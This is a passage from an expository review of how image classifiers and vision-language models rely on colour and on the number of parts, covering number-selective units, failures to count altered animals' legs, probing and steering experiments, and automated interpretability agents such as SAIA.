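Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Nauta and colleagues changed the photograph's hue slightly, recalculated the similarity for the same patch, and took the drop as the importance of hue. If d rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the similarity falls from about 2.4 to 1.1, so the importance of hue is 1.3. They did the same for saturation, contrast, shape and texture. They also adjusted the strength of the five changes so that each moved the network's activations by the same distance on average. This largely avoids the problem in Burgert and colleagues' comparison, where the changes were not equally strong.

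Each prototype's score is an average over all the training photographs, with more weight given to those that resemble the prototype. Suppose a second photograph doesn't contain the part, so its similarity is 0.1 and changing the hue has no effect. A plain average would halve the score from 1.3 to 0.65. The weighted average is (1.3 × 2.4 + 0 × 0.1) / 2.5, or about 1.25.

Saturation and contrast had only moderate effects throughout. The score for hue varied most. Hue was very important for some prototypes and nearly irrelevant for others, and it was not always possible to guess which. It dominated for a prototype that showed webbed red feet, although a person might assume that this prototype stood for the webbing. The closest matches from other species were birds with red feet. Another prototype showed a red eye, but its hue score was fairly low. Its closest matches had dark and light stripes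 around the eye, and the eye itself could be black.

These scores measure similarity to a prototype, and the experiment didn't test how often a change of hue alters the predicted species. The five changes also overlap a little, since smoothing away texture can blur a shape.

### When colour is a fair clue

Colour is a legitimate clue when its link with the class also holds in the pictures the classifier will later be used on. Red feet are a reliable clue to certain species because they will be red in new photographs too. Maple leaves change colour with the season, so a classifier that learned maples from October photographs will have trouble in June. In a set of vehicle pictures, Ge and colleagues found that colour was a strong clue for military vehicles because they were always green. A classifier that relies on this clue will have trouble with military vehicles painted for the desert.

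*Vision-language classification of Torsades de Pointes risk from pseudo-coloured ECG images* (2026) added colour to heart traces to help a model recognise the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. The model matches pictures with written descriptions. Colour raised its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on risky and safe traces, by 7.8 points, whether or not the description mentioned colour. Colour is a fair clue here as long as the same procedure colours every future trace.

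*Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, on biomedical images displayed in different colour maps. A colour map is a rule for turning shades of grey into colours, so it adds no information to the image. For one X-ray, the results agreed with those for the grey original under two colour maps but not under three others. Repeating an instruction to ignore colour made a detectable difference in only two of eight combinations of model and dataset, and in one of those it made the dependence on colour worse.

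Making a classifier ignore colour stops it from relying on accidental associations between colour and class, but also deprives it of useful colour clues. The network with the event-camera teacher gained 2.2 points on grey pictures and lost 4.2 on ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues also object to discarding colour, because the loss matters most for classes that look alike. Their design keeps colour information, and a shift in hue only rearranges the activations in a predictable way. On the synthetic shapes, it reduced the error after a hue shift from 51% to 0.03% or less.

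For the maples, Fröhlich and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of training on trees from every season. Leaf colour would then separate maples from oaks less well, but the network could still use colour for classes where it is reliable.

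## Whether image classifiers respond to the number of parts

Turning a picture grey removes its colour and leaves most of the rest alone, but no edit changes the number of parts without changing much else too. Taking a wheel off a tricycle also removes some rubber, edges and dark pixels, and any of these losses could change the predicted class. A classifier can respond to the number of wheels without counting them, because more wheels fill more of the picture.

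### Sensitivity to number without counting

Many convolutional networks average each feature over the whole picture just before computing the class. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a network of this kind on ImageNet. Its last convolutional layer has 768 features, each with a value at every position of a 7 by 7 grid, and the network computes the class from the average of each feature's 49 values. A feature that detects wheels therefore has a higher average when there are more wheels, although each value only detects wheels at one position.

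Suppose each wheel covers 3 of the 49 cells, and a wheel feature has an activation of 9.8 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. The feature's average over all 49 cells, x, is 3 × 9.8 / 49 = 0.6 for one wheel, 1.2 for two and 1.8 for three. Let the logits be 0.9 for unicycle, x for bicycle and 2x − 1.5 for tricycle.

| Picture | x | Unicycle | Bicycle | Tricycle | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
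| One wheel | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 | Unicycle |
| Two wheels | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Bicycle |
| Three wheels | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | Tricycle |
| Two wheels, seen closer | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | Tricycle |

The classifier gets all three counts right, but it only measures how much of the picture is wheel. In the last row, the bicycle is closer to the camera, so each wheel covers 4.5 cells, and the classifier labels it a tricycle. A distant tricycle with 2 cells per wheel would give 1.2 and be labelled a bicycle. Faint wheels, with an activation well below 9.8, would cause the same kind of mistake.

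This sensitivity depends on the averaging. If the network took the highest value on the grid instead, x would be 9.8 whether the image showed one, two or three wheels. Attention in a vision transformer can also lose information about the number of parts, because its weights add up to one. If all the weight falls on patches that show a wheel, their weighted average is much the same however many of them there are. Either design could still learn to represent the number of parts, but it would have to do so before taking the maximum or the weighted average.

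### The claim that single units respond to number

Nasr and colleagues made a stronger claim than the wheel example requires. They reported that single units in their network respond most to a particular number of things, although the network had only learned to classify objects. (It chose the right one of 1,000 classes for 49.9% of new photographs.)

They removed the classifying layers and showed the rest of the network pictures of 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30 dots. The pictures came in three sets:

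- **Standard.** All the dots had about the same radius.
- **Area and density.** The dots always covered 1,200 pixels in total, and the average distance between them stayed about the same.
- **Shape and outline.** The items were a mixture of circles, rectangles, ellipses and triangles, and for numbers above four they always filled the same pentagon.

Each of the three sets had seven pictures for each of the 16 numbers, making 336 pictures in all. For every unit in the last convolutional layer, the researchers ran an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups of pictures with the variation inside each group. A unit counted as number-selective if its activation differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01) but not between the three sets, and if the effect of number did not differ significantly from one set to another.

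Of the 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) qualified. A unit with random activations would pass about 1% of the time, which would give roughly 370 units, so luck alone doesn't explain the result. The units that passed had a preferred number, and their average activation fell off gradually on either side of it, much as in number-sensitive neurons in monkeys. Small numbers were the most common preference, with 1,110 units preferring one dot and only 24 preferring twenty. Units whose activation rose or fell with number in roughly a straight line, as the wheel average does, made up just 0.5% of the layer.

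The researchers then trained a small network on the selective units to judge whether two pictures had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This network only tested what information the units carried, and without the classifying layers, the experiment could not show whether the units affect the predicted class.

### The reply

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test with the same network design, three kinds of picture and rule for selecting units. They varied only the number of pictures, from 5 to 100 for each combination of number and kind of picture. With 20 pictures per combination instead of 7, the share of selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero.

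The selective units disappeared with more data because a unit qualifies partly by showing no detectable effect of the dot set, and a test with few pictures easily misses such an effect. A unit that responds to both number and dot size can therefore qualify with 7 pictures but not with 80.

Zhang and Wu also ran the original test on a network with random weights, and 12.8% of its units qualified, more than in the trained network. They treat this as an absurd result that discredits the test and conclude that a network trained on objects has no number sense.

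The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. With enough pictures, even a trivial effect of dot size becomes significant and disqualifies a unit, so the fall to zero shows only that the units don't respond purely to number, not that number has no influence on them. Still, units can pass the stricter test. When Zhang and Wu trained the same design to name the number of dots, 68.4% of its units qualified, and about 60% still did with 100 pictures per combination, far more than in the network trained on objects.

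Even the network trained on number had not learned to recognise number in general. It was right on 95.6% of new pictures like those it had trained on, but only 64.2% when the size of the dots varied by 50% more. Its selective units also disappeared on these altered pictures as the test grew. The errors were mostly on large numbers. Zhang and Wu report 95% accuracy for one dot, 88% for four, 69% for ten and 36% for thirty. This is mildly encouraging for counting parts such as wheels and legs, which usually come in small numbers.

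### What later studies add

There seems to be no direct published answer to this critique. Two of the original researchers, Nasr and Nieder, returned to the subject a year later in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021), but they don't discuss it. They tested the same design with zero to four dots and 40 pictures per combination. This time 10.47% of the units qualified, which at first sight contradicts the steep fall that Zhang and Wu found.

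But the tests differ in more than size, so the result doesn't settle the dispute. An empty picture never varies, so Nasr and Nieder added random noise to the activations throughout the network. Noise increases the variation inside each group, which makes a small effect of the dot set harder to detect and could allow more units to pass the test for number selectivity. The empty pictures may also have increased the number that passed, because a unit that only distinguishes dots from an empty picture shows a strong effect of "number". About a fifth of the selective units preferred zero.

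In an untrained version of this network, even more units qualified (16.91%), though their activations were much more variable than those of the trained units. Nasr and Nieder think that processing a picture in layers produces a rough sensitivity to number, which training on objects then refines.

They also trained a classifier to name the number of dots from the selective units, and it was right 84.6% of the time. Silencing the units that preferred zero made it worse at recognising an empty picture, but silencing an equal number of other selective units did not. These units therefore mattered to a classifier trained to use them, but nobody tested whether silencing them would change the class assigned to a photograph of a spider or a tricycle.

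*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) moves the question from single units to whole layers. The study first ran the usual test for units that respond to number on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and found them in 7.7% of units before training on ImageNet and 5.7% after. Simple classifiers trained on the network's activations identified which of two pictures had more dots with 84.5% accuracy before ImageNet training and 85.4% after. By these measures, learning to recognise objects adds almost nothing to the network's sensitivity to number.

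The trained and untrained networks differed when number and proportion conflicted. The pictures now contained black and white dots, and the classifier had to choose the one with the higher proportion of white. In the hard cases, that picture had fewer white dots, as when three out of four dots are white in one picture and five out of ten in the other. Choices based on the untrained network's activations were correct 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, while those based on the trained network's activations were correct 60.6% of the time.

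That score should be interpreted cautiously, because a network trained on images of pure noise scored 72.5% on the same hard cases. The noise-trained network scored only 52.3% when the two clues agreed, compared with 78.9% for the network trained on photographs, so it was probably not detecting proportion well.

The stronger evidence comes from Cho and colleagues, who compared the directions in which a network's activations change with number to the directions in which they change with proportion. Training on ImageNet increased the angle between the two sets of directions in all 12 models they tested, including several vision transformers. They then altered the activations to widen or narrow this angle. When the angle was wider, deleting the proportion directions did less damage to a classifier that read number.

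Training on objects therefore seems to make number easier to separate from another quantity, even if it creates no units that respond only to number. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* similarly finds, by comparing a trained AlexNet with an untrained one, that a code for number emerges across a group of units with training. It suggests that this code comes from learning to separate objects from their backgrounds.

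### Number, area and edges

Dots are simpler than wheels, but even with dots it is hard to change number alone. In most of these pictures the dots are white on black, so their total area also sets the brightness of the picture. Experimenters often hold the area fixed for this reason, which leaves another clue in place. If n equal circles have a total area A, the total length of their edges is

2 × √(π × A × n)

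so four circles have twice as much edge as one. Holding the total edge length C fixed instead gives a total area of

C² / (4 × π × n)

and four circles then cover only a quarter of the area of one. No set of equal circles can hold both fixed while the number changes.

Image classifiers can learn to distinguish few objects from many. In *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023) trained ResNet-50, a plain vision transformer and Swin, a transformer that merges neighbouring patches as it processes the image, to answer "few" for one or two circles and "many" for six or seven. They used six kinds of picture and tested each network on new pictures of the kind it was trained on. Error rates were at most 6.8% for Swin and 9.3% for ResNet-50, but ranged from 1.9% to 37.9% for the plain vision transformer.

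However, when the networks were trained on circles with a fixed total edge length and tested on a different kind, they all sometimes reversed their answers, giving "many" for small numbers and "few" for large ones. Kajić and Nematzadeh suspect that the networks had learned to use the total white area. Less white meant more circles in the training pictures, but it means fewer in pictures where every circle has the same size, so the same rule gives the opposite answer.

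Training on five of the six kinds at once helped, especially for ResNet-50 and Swin, but the networks still failed on circles drawn as outlines with a fixed total edge length. They were trained on only a few hundred or a few thousand pictures, all of circles, so a network trained on a larger and more varied set might do better. The vision-language models in *NumerosityVLM* (2026) did better when the total area was fixed, so models do not always depend on area.

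Edges may explain why an earlier network miscounted the shapes in some pictures. Wu, Zhang and Shu (2018), in *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity*, trained a convolutional network to name the number of white circles on a black background, from one to six. They made the number of circles independent of their total area, and the network was almost perfect on new pictures of the same kind. They then tested it on altered pictures. The averages below for size and for rings are calculated from their results for each number.

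| Change | Correct on average | One item named "one" | Six items named "six" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes vary 50% more | 86% | 100% | 55% |
| Squares | 76% | 88% | 98% |
| Triangles | 45% | 33% | 93% |
| Black circles on white | 42% | 16% | 25% |
| White rings | 22% | 0.4% | 99% |

With squares, triangles and rings, nearly all of the network's wrong answers were too high. It still did well on images with six shapes because six was the highest answer it could give. A square has about 13% more edge than a circle of the same area, an equilateral triangle has about 29% more, and a ring has an inner edge as well as an outer one. The errors grow in the same order, which would happen if the network partly used edge length to estimate number. Edge length can't be the whole explanation, because swapping black and white doesn't move any edges but made the network's answers much less accurate.

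Wu and colleagues then blocked this shortcut by training the network on line drawings of many shapes, scaled so that total edge length had nearly the same distribution for every number. Accuracy on such drawings was between 79% and 100%, depending on the number. A network can therefore learn to recognise small numbers across different shapes, at least when the edges have already been extracted.

Guan and Loew (2021), in *Understanding the Ability of Deep Neural Networks to Count Connected Components*, show that measuring area is much easier for a network than counting parts. A network can count white pixels by giving every pixel a weight of one and adding them up, which is the simplest form of the wheel average. Their networks learned this from pictures with 1,000 to 3,000 white pixels and were wrong by about 0.1% on pictures with up to 10,000.

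Four kinds of network were trained to count separate objects, but none learned to do so in general. Their predictions failed when the objects in the test pictures differed in size or shape from those in training, even in pictures where the white area was always about 5,000 pixels. Part of the difficulty is that a single white pixel can join two circles into one object, which changes the number of objects but hardly changes the white area.

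Guan and Loew conclude that networks of this kind can't learn to count objects regardless of their shape and size. Their experiments are too small to establish this for every network, and a classifier doesn't need such a general ability. As they acknowledge, networks have successfully counted particular things, such as cars and leaves. To tell bicycles from tricycles, a network only has to handle wheels in the positions and sizes that appear in photographs.

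### A test that would settle it

In all of these experiments, researchers either read number from a network's activations or trained a network to name it. None of them changed the number of legs, wheels, petals or spots on an object and recorded which class an ordinary classifier gave it. The evidence that number can change a classifier's decision is therefore much weaker than the evidence for colour, where researchers have recoloured leaves and seen the classification change from maple to oak.

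Spiders and insects would make a good first test, because spiders have eight legs and insects have six. Nasr and colleagues' network correctly classified one photograph of a wolf spider but ranked "long-horned beetle" second, ahead of two other kinds of spider. The eight legs evidently did not rule out an insect, though this is only one photograph.

An experimenter could make three-dimensional models of spiders and draw each at many sizes and angles, in four versions:

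| | Full leg area | Three quarters of the leg area |
|---|---|---|
| Eight legs | Normal spider | All legs thinner |
| Six legs | Two legs removed, the rest thicker | Two legs removed |

For every picture, the experimenter would record the predicted class and d, the highest spider logit minus the highest insect logit. The effect of leg number is the average drop in d from eight legs to six within each column. The effect of area is the average drop in d from the left column to the right within each row.

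The invented wheel classifier can be tested on four pictures, which combine two or three wheels with a total wheel area of 6 or 9 cells. The tricycle logit minus the bicycle logit is x − 1.5, which is 0.3 for both pictures with 9 cells and −0.3 for both with 6. The effect of area is therefore 0.6 and the effect of number is zero, even though the classifier gets every count right when the wheels have their usual size.

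Six thick legs have less edge than eight normal ones, so the effect of edge length needs a separate check. Six legs of normal thickness, each a third longer, would keep both total area and total edge length nearly the same. They would also spread wider, so this test can't isolate the number of legs on its own. An effect that appeared with both thicker legs and longer legs would be hard to explain by anything except their number.

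A six-legged spider might also lose its class just because it looks strange, so the experimenter should also add two legs to beetles. If the classifier uses leg number, its predictions for those beetles should shift towards the spider classes, not just away from "beetle". The same design would work for wheels, petals and spots. It should include several classifiers, some of which don't average over a grid. If the class rarely changed, the networks might still contain information about number, as Cho and colleagues' results suggest, but that information would have little effect on decisions about the classes tested.

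## Counting legs and stripes in vision-language models

Researchers have made pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs and asked vision-language models, which answer questions in text, how many legs each animal has. The models usually answered wrongly. The researchers didn't test ordinary classifiers or ask the models to name the animal, but the pattern of mistakes is relevant to whether changing the number of parts is likely to change the class a classifier chooses.

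### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, had an image generator draw well-known animals from the side and then add one leg to each. They checked the results by hand and kept 91 animals: 68 mammals with five legs and 23 birds with three. They also made images of shoes and cars with altered logos, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes, and of national flags with one star or stripe too many or too few.

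The prompts were "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." Neither names the animal, so the wording doesn't suggest a number. Five leading models from the first half of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, identified and counted everything correctly in a set of unaltered pictures. For altered pictures, the models nearly always gave the unaltered subject's number.

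| Altered pictures | Correct count | Usual count |
|---|---|---|
| Animals' legs | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |

The models' average accuracy on leg counts was 2.12%, and two of the five never got one right. They did worse on flag stripes (4.5%) than on stars (11.8%), perhaps because stripes touch each other. They also did worse on car logos (0.4%) than on shoe logos (17.6%), perhaps because a logo takes up so little of a picture of a car.

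People can usually count the extra legs if they have enough time. Vo and colleagues showed the altered animals to 78 people for between a fifth of a second and two seconds. With two seconds, people counted the legs correctly 94% of the time. With a fifth of a second, they were right only 50% of the time, and about a third of their answers were the animal's usual number of legs, which is the same mistake the models make.

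The models also failed an easier test, in which they saw the original animal and the altered one side by side and had to say whether both had the same number of legs. They correctly answered "no" for only 12% of the pairs.

### Results for newer models

Those five models are now old. GPT-5, released later in 2025, did little better on legs, scoring 4.8%. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from mid-2026.

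The test uses 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair has a normal picture and one in which an image generator has changed the number of one part, such as a rabbit with four ears, a car with six wheels or a hand with seven fingers. The models chose between the correct count, the usual count and two other numbers.

On average, the 16 models were right on 91.6% of the normal pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, a model with downloadable weights, had the best score on altered pictures, 64.6%.

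These scores are far higher than 2.12%, but the two tests differ too much to compare directly. The newer one is multiple-choice, covers many subjects besides animals, and often adds several parts at once. Its main results also understate what current models can do, because the researchers turned reasoning off and stronger models have come out since.

When the models miscounted, they still mostly gave the usual count. They chose it for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%, so it made up 77% of the errors. It would have made up about a third if the models had guessed at random among the three wrong options. The list of options did not cause this, because the results were similar when the models had to supply the number themselves.

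Missing parts caused more trouble than extra ones. The models gave the usual count for 64–67% of the pictures with parts removed, compared with 22–36% of those with parts added. "Bugs", the category that includes spiders, were the hardest. The models counted correctly 20% of the time and gave the usual count 73% of the time. Large numbers are part of the reason, since accuracy fell from 69% for pictures with two of the counted part to 20% for those with seven or more. But difficulty with large numbers alone would not explain why the models gave the usual count so often.

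### Which way the influence runs

In the invented wheel classifier, the wheels determine the class, so more wheel in the picture changes "bicycle" to "tricycle". In these tests, the reverse seems to happen. The model recognises a dog, probably from its head, fur and outline, and that recognition determines the number of legs it reports.

A simple sum shows how the two sources of information can compete. Suppose the model scores each possible answer by adding what it has learned about dogs to what the picture shows. For a dog with five legs, the scores might be:

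| Answer | From knowledge of dogs | From the picture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Five | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The model answers "four". For a normal dog, "four" would score 3 + 2 = 5, and it would still score highest if the picture contributed nothing. High accuracy on normal pictures therefore doesn't show that a model is counting. Researchers have tried to get the right answer for the five-legged dog both by weakening the contribution from knowledge and by strengthening the contribution from the picture.

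Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, to make the subject harder to recognise. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their pictures, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38% across all their tasks, which also included chessboards and optical illusions.

The name of the subject seems to matter less than its appearance. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference in the 2026 test. In the 2025 test, adding names to the questions lowered two models' average accuracy from 18.4% to 13.7%, but most of that drop came from chess pieces. Accuracy on legs was already close to zero and didn't change.

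Attempts to strengthen the contribution from the picture also had small effects. Warning the models that some images were altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and switching on reasoning in four of them raised it by 3.8. Alzahrani and colleagues also intervened inside the 14 models with downloadable weights. They multiplied the attention on the counted parts by a factor α, in selected parts of the network, and rescaled all the attention weights to add up to one. If the extra ears of a rabbit had 10% of the attention and α is 3, their share becomes

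0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25%

This raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average, which is a generous estimate because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best. None of these changes comes close to closing the 42-point gap between normal and altered pictures.

Models that can mark the location of each part do much better. When Molmo-72B marked points on the picture before answering, it counted the legs of Vo and colleagues' altered animals correctly 90% of the time. The much smaller Moondream-2B scored 74% using a counting function that returns a list of points. Telling the five original models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy only from 2.1% to 2.8%.

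### Reading the right count inside the model

If a model gives the answer "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has, it may not have detected the fifth leg, or it may have detected the leg without using that information in its answer. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Pang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides counting into three steps: separating the objects, combining them into a quantity, and turning that quantity into a number word. A failure at any step can produce the same wrong answer.

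Vo and colleagues tested whether information about an extra leg is present in the output of a vision-language model's image encoder, the part that processes the picture before the language model receives it. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the encoder output of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision. The probe distinguished four-legged mammals from five-legged ones with 95% accuracy. The full model was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

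This is good evidence that the encoder's activations differ in some way between the two kinds of picture, but the difference may not be the number of legs. The probe used activations averaged over the whole picture, so it could have measured the amount of leg, much as the wheel classifier measures the amount of wheel. The image generator had probably also put the five-legged animals through an extra round of editing, which could leave traces that a probe can detect.

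El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, used simpler pictures of one to nine separate objects on a white background. They studied four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained probes on the activations at the end of the question, just before the answer. One set of probes predicted the true count, another predicted the model's own answer, and a third predicted whether that answer was wrong.

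Most types of probe recovered the true count with scores above 80% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. These probes worked best in earlier layers than the probes for the model's answer did. For the smallest model, InternVL2-1B, probes also detected wrong answers with a score above 90%.

The researchers then compared the directions that the two kinds of count probe use. They measured the similarity of two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles, and 0.6 for the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). For whole probes, the measure averages over several pairs.

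The more flexible probes scored close to 0, and the linear ones scored somewhat higher. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model represents the true count along different directions from the ones that drive its answer. They may be right, but a low score is weak evidence on its own, because two flexible probes trained on the same target can also end up with quite different weights.

### Steering towards the right count

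Steering is a stronger test, because it changes the activations and measures the effect on the answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues did this with InternVL2-1B. Suppose a picture shows five objects and the model answers "four". The direction of the push is the probe's weights for five minus its weights for four, rescaled to length 1:

new activations = x + α × RMS(x) × direction

Here x is the list of activations at the end of the question, RMS(x) is the typical size of its entries, and α sets the strength.

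On pictures of objects with different shapes and colours, accuracy rose from about 27% to a peak of about 46%. It rose by 6 to 8 points on two of the other three sets of pictures. Pushing in a random direction didn't help and usually lowered accuracy. Pushing too hard along the probe's direction could also lower it below where it started.

The experiment shows that these directions can influence the answer, but the researchers had to know the correct count to choose the direction. It is therefore unsurprising that the answers moved towards that count, and more than half were still wrong at the peak. The pushes were also very large. The researchers tried values of α from 5 to 65, and for a list of about 900 numbers, typical of a model this small, a push with α = 30 is as large as the original activations. Such a push may put the network in a state that no picture would produce.

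The probes that predict wrong answers have a more practical use, because once trained they don't need the correct count. When a probe predicted an error, the researchers told the model that its answer was definitely wrong and asked again. This raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average and by up to 15.6. In the case with the largest gain, asking again about every picture worked just as well. For InternVL2-1B, though, asking again every time sometimes lowered accuracy, while asking again only when the probe predicted an error raised it. The method also helped on CountBench, a set of real-world pictures.

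### Removing stones from a Go board

Pang and colleagues tested whether each object in the image representation separately affects the reported count. They trained a tiny model from scratch to count the black stones on a Go board and ignore the white ones. Each stone was exactly the size of one image patch. The model learned to count up to 49 stones in pictures and up to 99 characters in text.

The model made no mistakes on boards with up to 49 stones. The researchers then used a probe to find the patches containing black stones and hid some of them from the model's attention. They also describe this as replacing the stones with background noise. If the model adds up the stones, hiding k of them should lower its answer by exactly k.

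It did so almost every time for k = 1 to 4, but in only 77.2% of cases for k = 5 (73.25% according to the caption of their chart). They suggest that hiding so many patches disturbs the distribution of attention.

This is the cleanest case so far of changing a number inside a network and getting a matching change in the output, but it doesn't show that the network counted the black stones. All the stones were the same size, so a network that measured the black area and divided it by the area of one stone would give the same answers. The white stones only rule out the possibility that the network measured the total area of all the stones.

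The same model failed completely on boards with 50 or more stones, although it could count that many characters in text. Its answers clustered at 49, the largest number of stones it had trained on, and at small numbers such as 5 and 6. Sometimes it gave no answer. But a probe trained on boards with up to 49 stones still found every black stone on boards with as many as 120. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model fails at the last step, turning a quantity into a number word.

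Their probe doesn't fully support this, because it only detects whether a patch contains a black stone. The researchers added up its results outside the network. The probe shows that the network separates the stones, but not that it adds them up.

A second task is more informative on that point. The model had to determine whether a board and a list of characters contained the same number of items. For boards with 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That score requires some information about quantity, though a rough estimate might be enough.

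They found a similar gap in Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model that they did not train. On small boards with up to 20 stones, probes on its image encoder were off by less than 0.1 stones on average, while the model's own answers got steadily worse above about four stones. These probes also worked patch by patch, so the same objection applies.

### Following the count through the layers

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) traced the count with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They made 100 pairs of pictures with the same layout but different numbers of black dots, for example three and five. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the three-dot picture, replaced some of its activations with those from the five-dot picture, and checked whether the answer changed from three to five.

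Replacing the image patches' activations often changed the answer in layers before layer 15. After that, this effect dropped sharply and the effect of replacing activations at the last position in the prompt grew, peaking at layer 23. The information that determines the answer therefore seems to move from the image to the text between layers 15 and 22. The correct number became the model's top candidate only in the last two layers, 27 and 28.

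Patching shows where the information has an effect, which a probe can't do. Che and colleagues are also sceptical of probing because a linear probe can reach over 99% accuracy on pictures this simple before the vision-language model has processed the input. A probe's success on dots or Go stones may therefore reflect the pictures more than the model.

They also offer a different explanation of the errors, which is that the model often has no exact count for larger numbers. When they drew the model's activations on a flat map, the pictures with one to four dots formed separate groups, while those with more dots overlapped more and more. The model's answers are consistent with this explanation, since it was exactly right for 76% of the dot pictures and within one for 96%. The map is weaker evidence, because groups that overlap on it may be separate in the full space of activations.

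### Seeing or answering

The evidence that the models go wrong in answering rather than in seeing is strongest for familiar objects with few parts. Tripling the width and height of the pictures raised average accuracy in Vo and colleagues' tests only from 15% to 18%, though larger pictures should have helped more if the models merely had trouble seeing a fifth leg. The models also tended to give the usual count, which suggests that knowledge about the object influenced their answers. LLaVA-OneVision did better with plain rectangles, which have no usual number, and told four from five with 66% accuracy.

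The evidence from attention is less consistent. In CounterCount, Qwen3-VL-8B gave 35% more attention to the counted parts when it was right than when it was wrong, which suggests that wrong answers come partly from overlooking them. But Vo and colleagues report a case where Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five circles of an altered Audi logo and still answered "four".

When models miscount larger numbers of dots or stones, the error can't come from what they know about a familiar object. A plausible explanation is that their representations of different totals overlap. Pang and colleagues' probes show that the model represents the stones separately, while Che and colleagues' map suggests that it does not separate the totals. Both can be true if the model detects each object but adds them up imprecisely. The dispute is partly about two different failures: reporting four legs on a five-legged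 dog, and reporting eleven stones when there are twelve.

### What this means for changing a class

The steering, stone-hiding and patching experiments all used shapes, stones or dots on plain backgrounds. The change in attention was the only intervention on models' internal activations that used images of lifelike objects, and its effect was small. Skills learned on simple pictures carry over to some extent. After Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on 8,000 simple synthetic images, its accuracy on other counting tests rose by 8.4 points on average. But that doesn't show that a model uses the same steps to count a dog's five legs and five stones on a board.

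The tests with altered animals also did not ask the models to name the animal. But a model that reports eight legs for a spider with four has presumably recognised the spider without needing all eight. If so, removing legs would be a poor way to change its answer from "spider" to "insect".

An ordinary classifier has no language model to supply the usual number of legs, but it may still ignore the number because it can identify the animal without it. Dogs and cats both have four legs, so counting them doesn't help to tell the two apart. Spiders and insects have different numbers of legs, but the rest of the body may be enough to distinguish them.

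Training can make a classifier decide by a count, or by something closely tied to it. Vo and colleagues' probe was in effect a classifier with two classes, "four legs" and "five legs". The training examples in the two classes differed in little besides the number of legs, and the probe was 95% accurate.

The pairs in CounterCount could test this more directly. An experimenter could show the models a tricycle with a wheel removed, or a unicorn without its horn, and ask what it is instead of how many parts it has. The same pictures would work for ordinary classifiers that have the relevant classes. As a control, the experimenter could remove an equally large part that doesn't distinguish the classes, such as the tricycle's seat.

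## Software agents that search for the traits a model relies on

Most of the experiments so far began with a person's guess about which trait mattered. Fröhlich and colleagues, for example, suspected leaf colour before they recoloured any maples or oaks. StylEx finds traits without such a guess, but people still have to name them. Researchers have since built programs that guess, test and name traits with little human help. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) tested one of these programs, SAIA, on 130 purpose-built detectors and two widely used vision models.

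### Guessing, testing and starting again

SAIA is a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that can write and run code. It receives a vision model to study and the name of something that model recognises, such as "teddy bear". Its code can get the vision model's score for any image, fetch the 15 ImageNet photographs with the highest scores, generate images from a written description and edit existing ones. A run has six steps:

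1. The agent looks at high-scoring photographs and lists traits that might explain the scores.
2. It generates or edits images to test each trait, for example by changing the colour of a suit, and reads the new scores.
3. It revises the list and repeats the tests until it reaches a conclusion.
4. A separate copy of the language model uses that conclusion to write ten descriptions of images that should score high and ten of images that should score low. All 20 include the object, but only the first ten include the trait.
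5. An image generator draws the 20 images and the vision model scores them.
6. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, the run ends. Otherwise the agent receives the images and scores and starts again with new guesses.

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) introduced an earlier agent, MAIA, in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. MAIA's procedure is much like SAIA's first three steps, and SAIA adds the last three. When a new round begins, SAIA's instructions attribute the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist", which may make the language model more likely to abandon it. Most runs take two to four rounds, and the maximum is ten. Ten rounds cost about $3.

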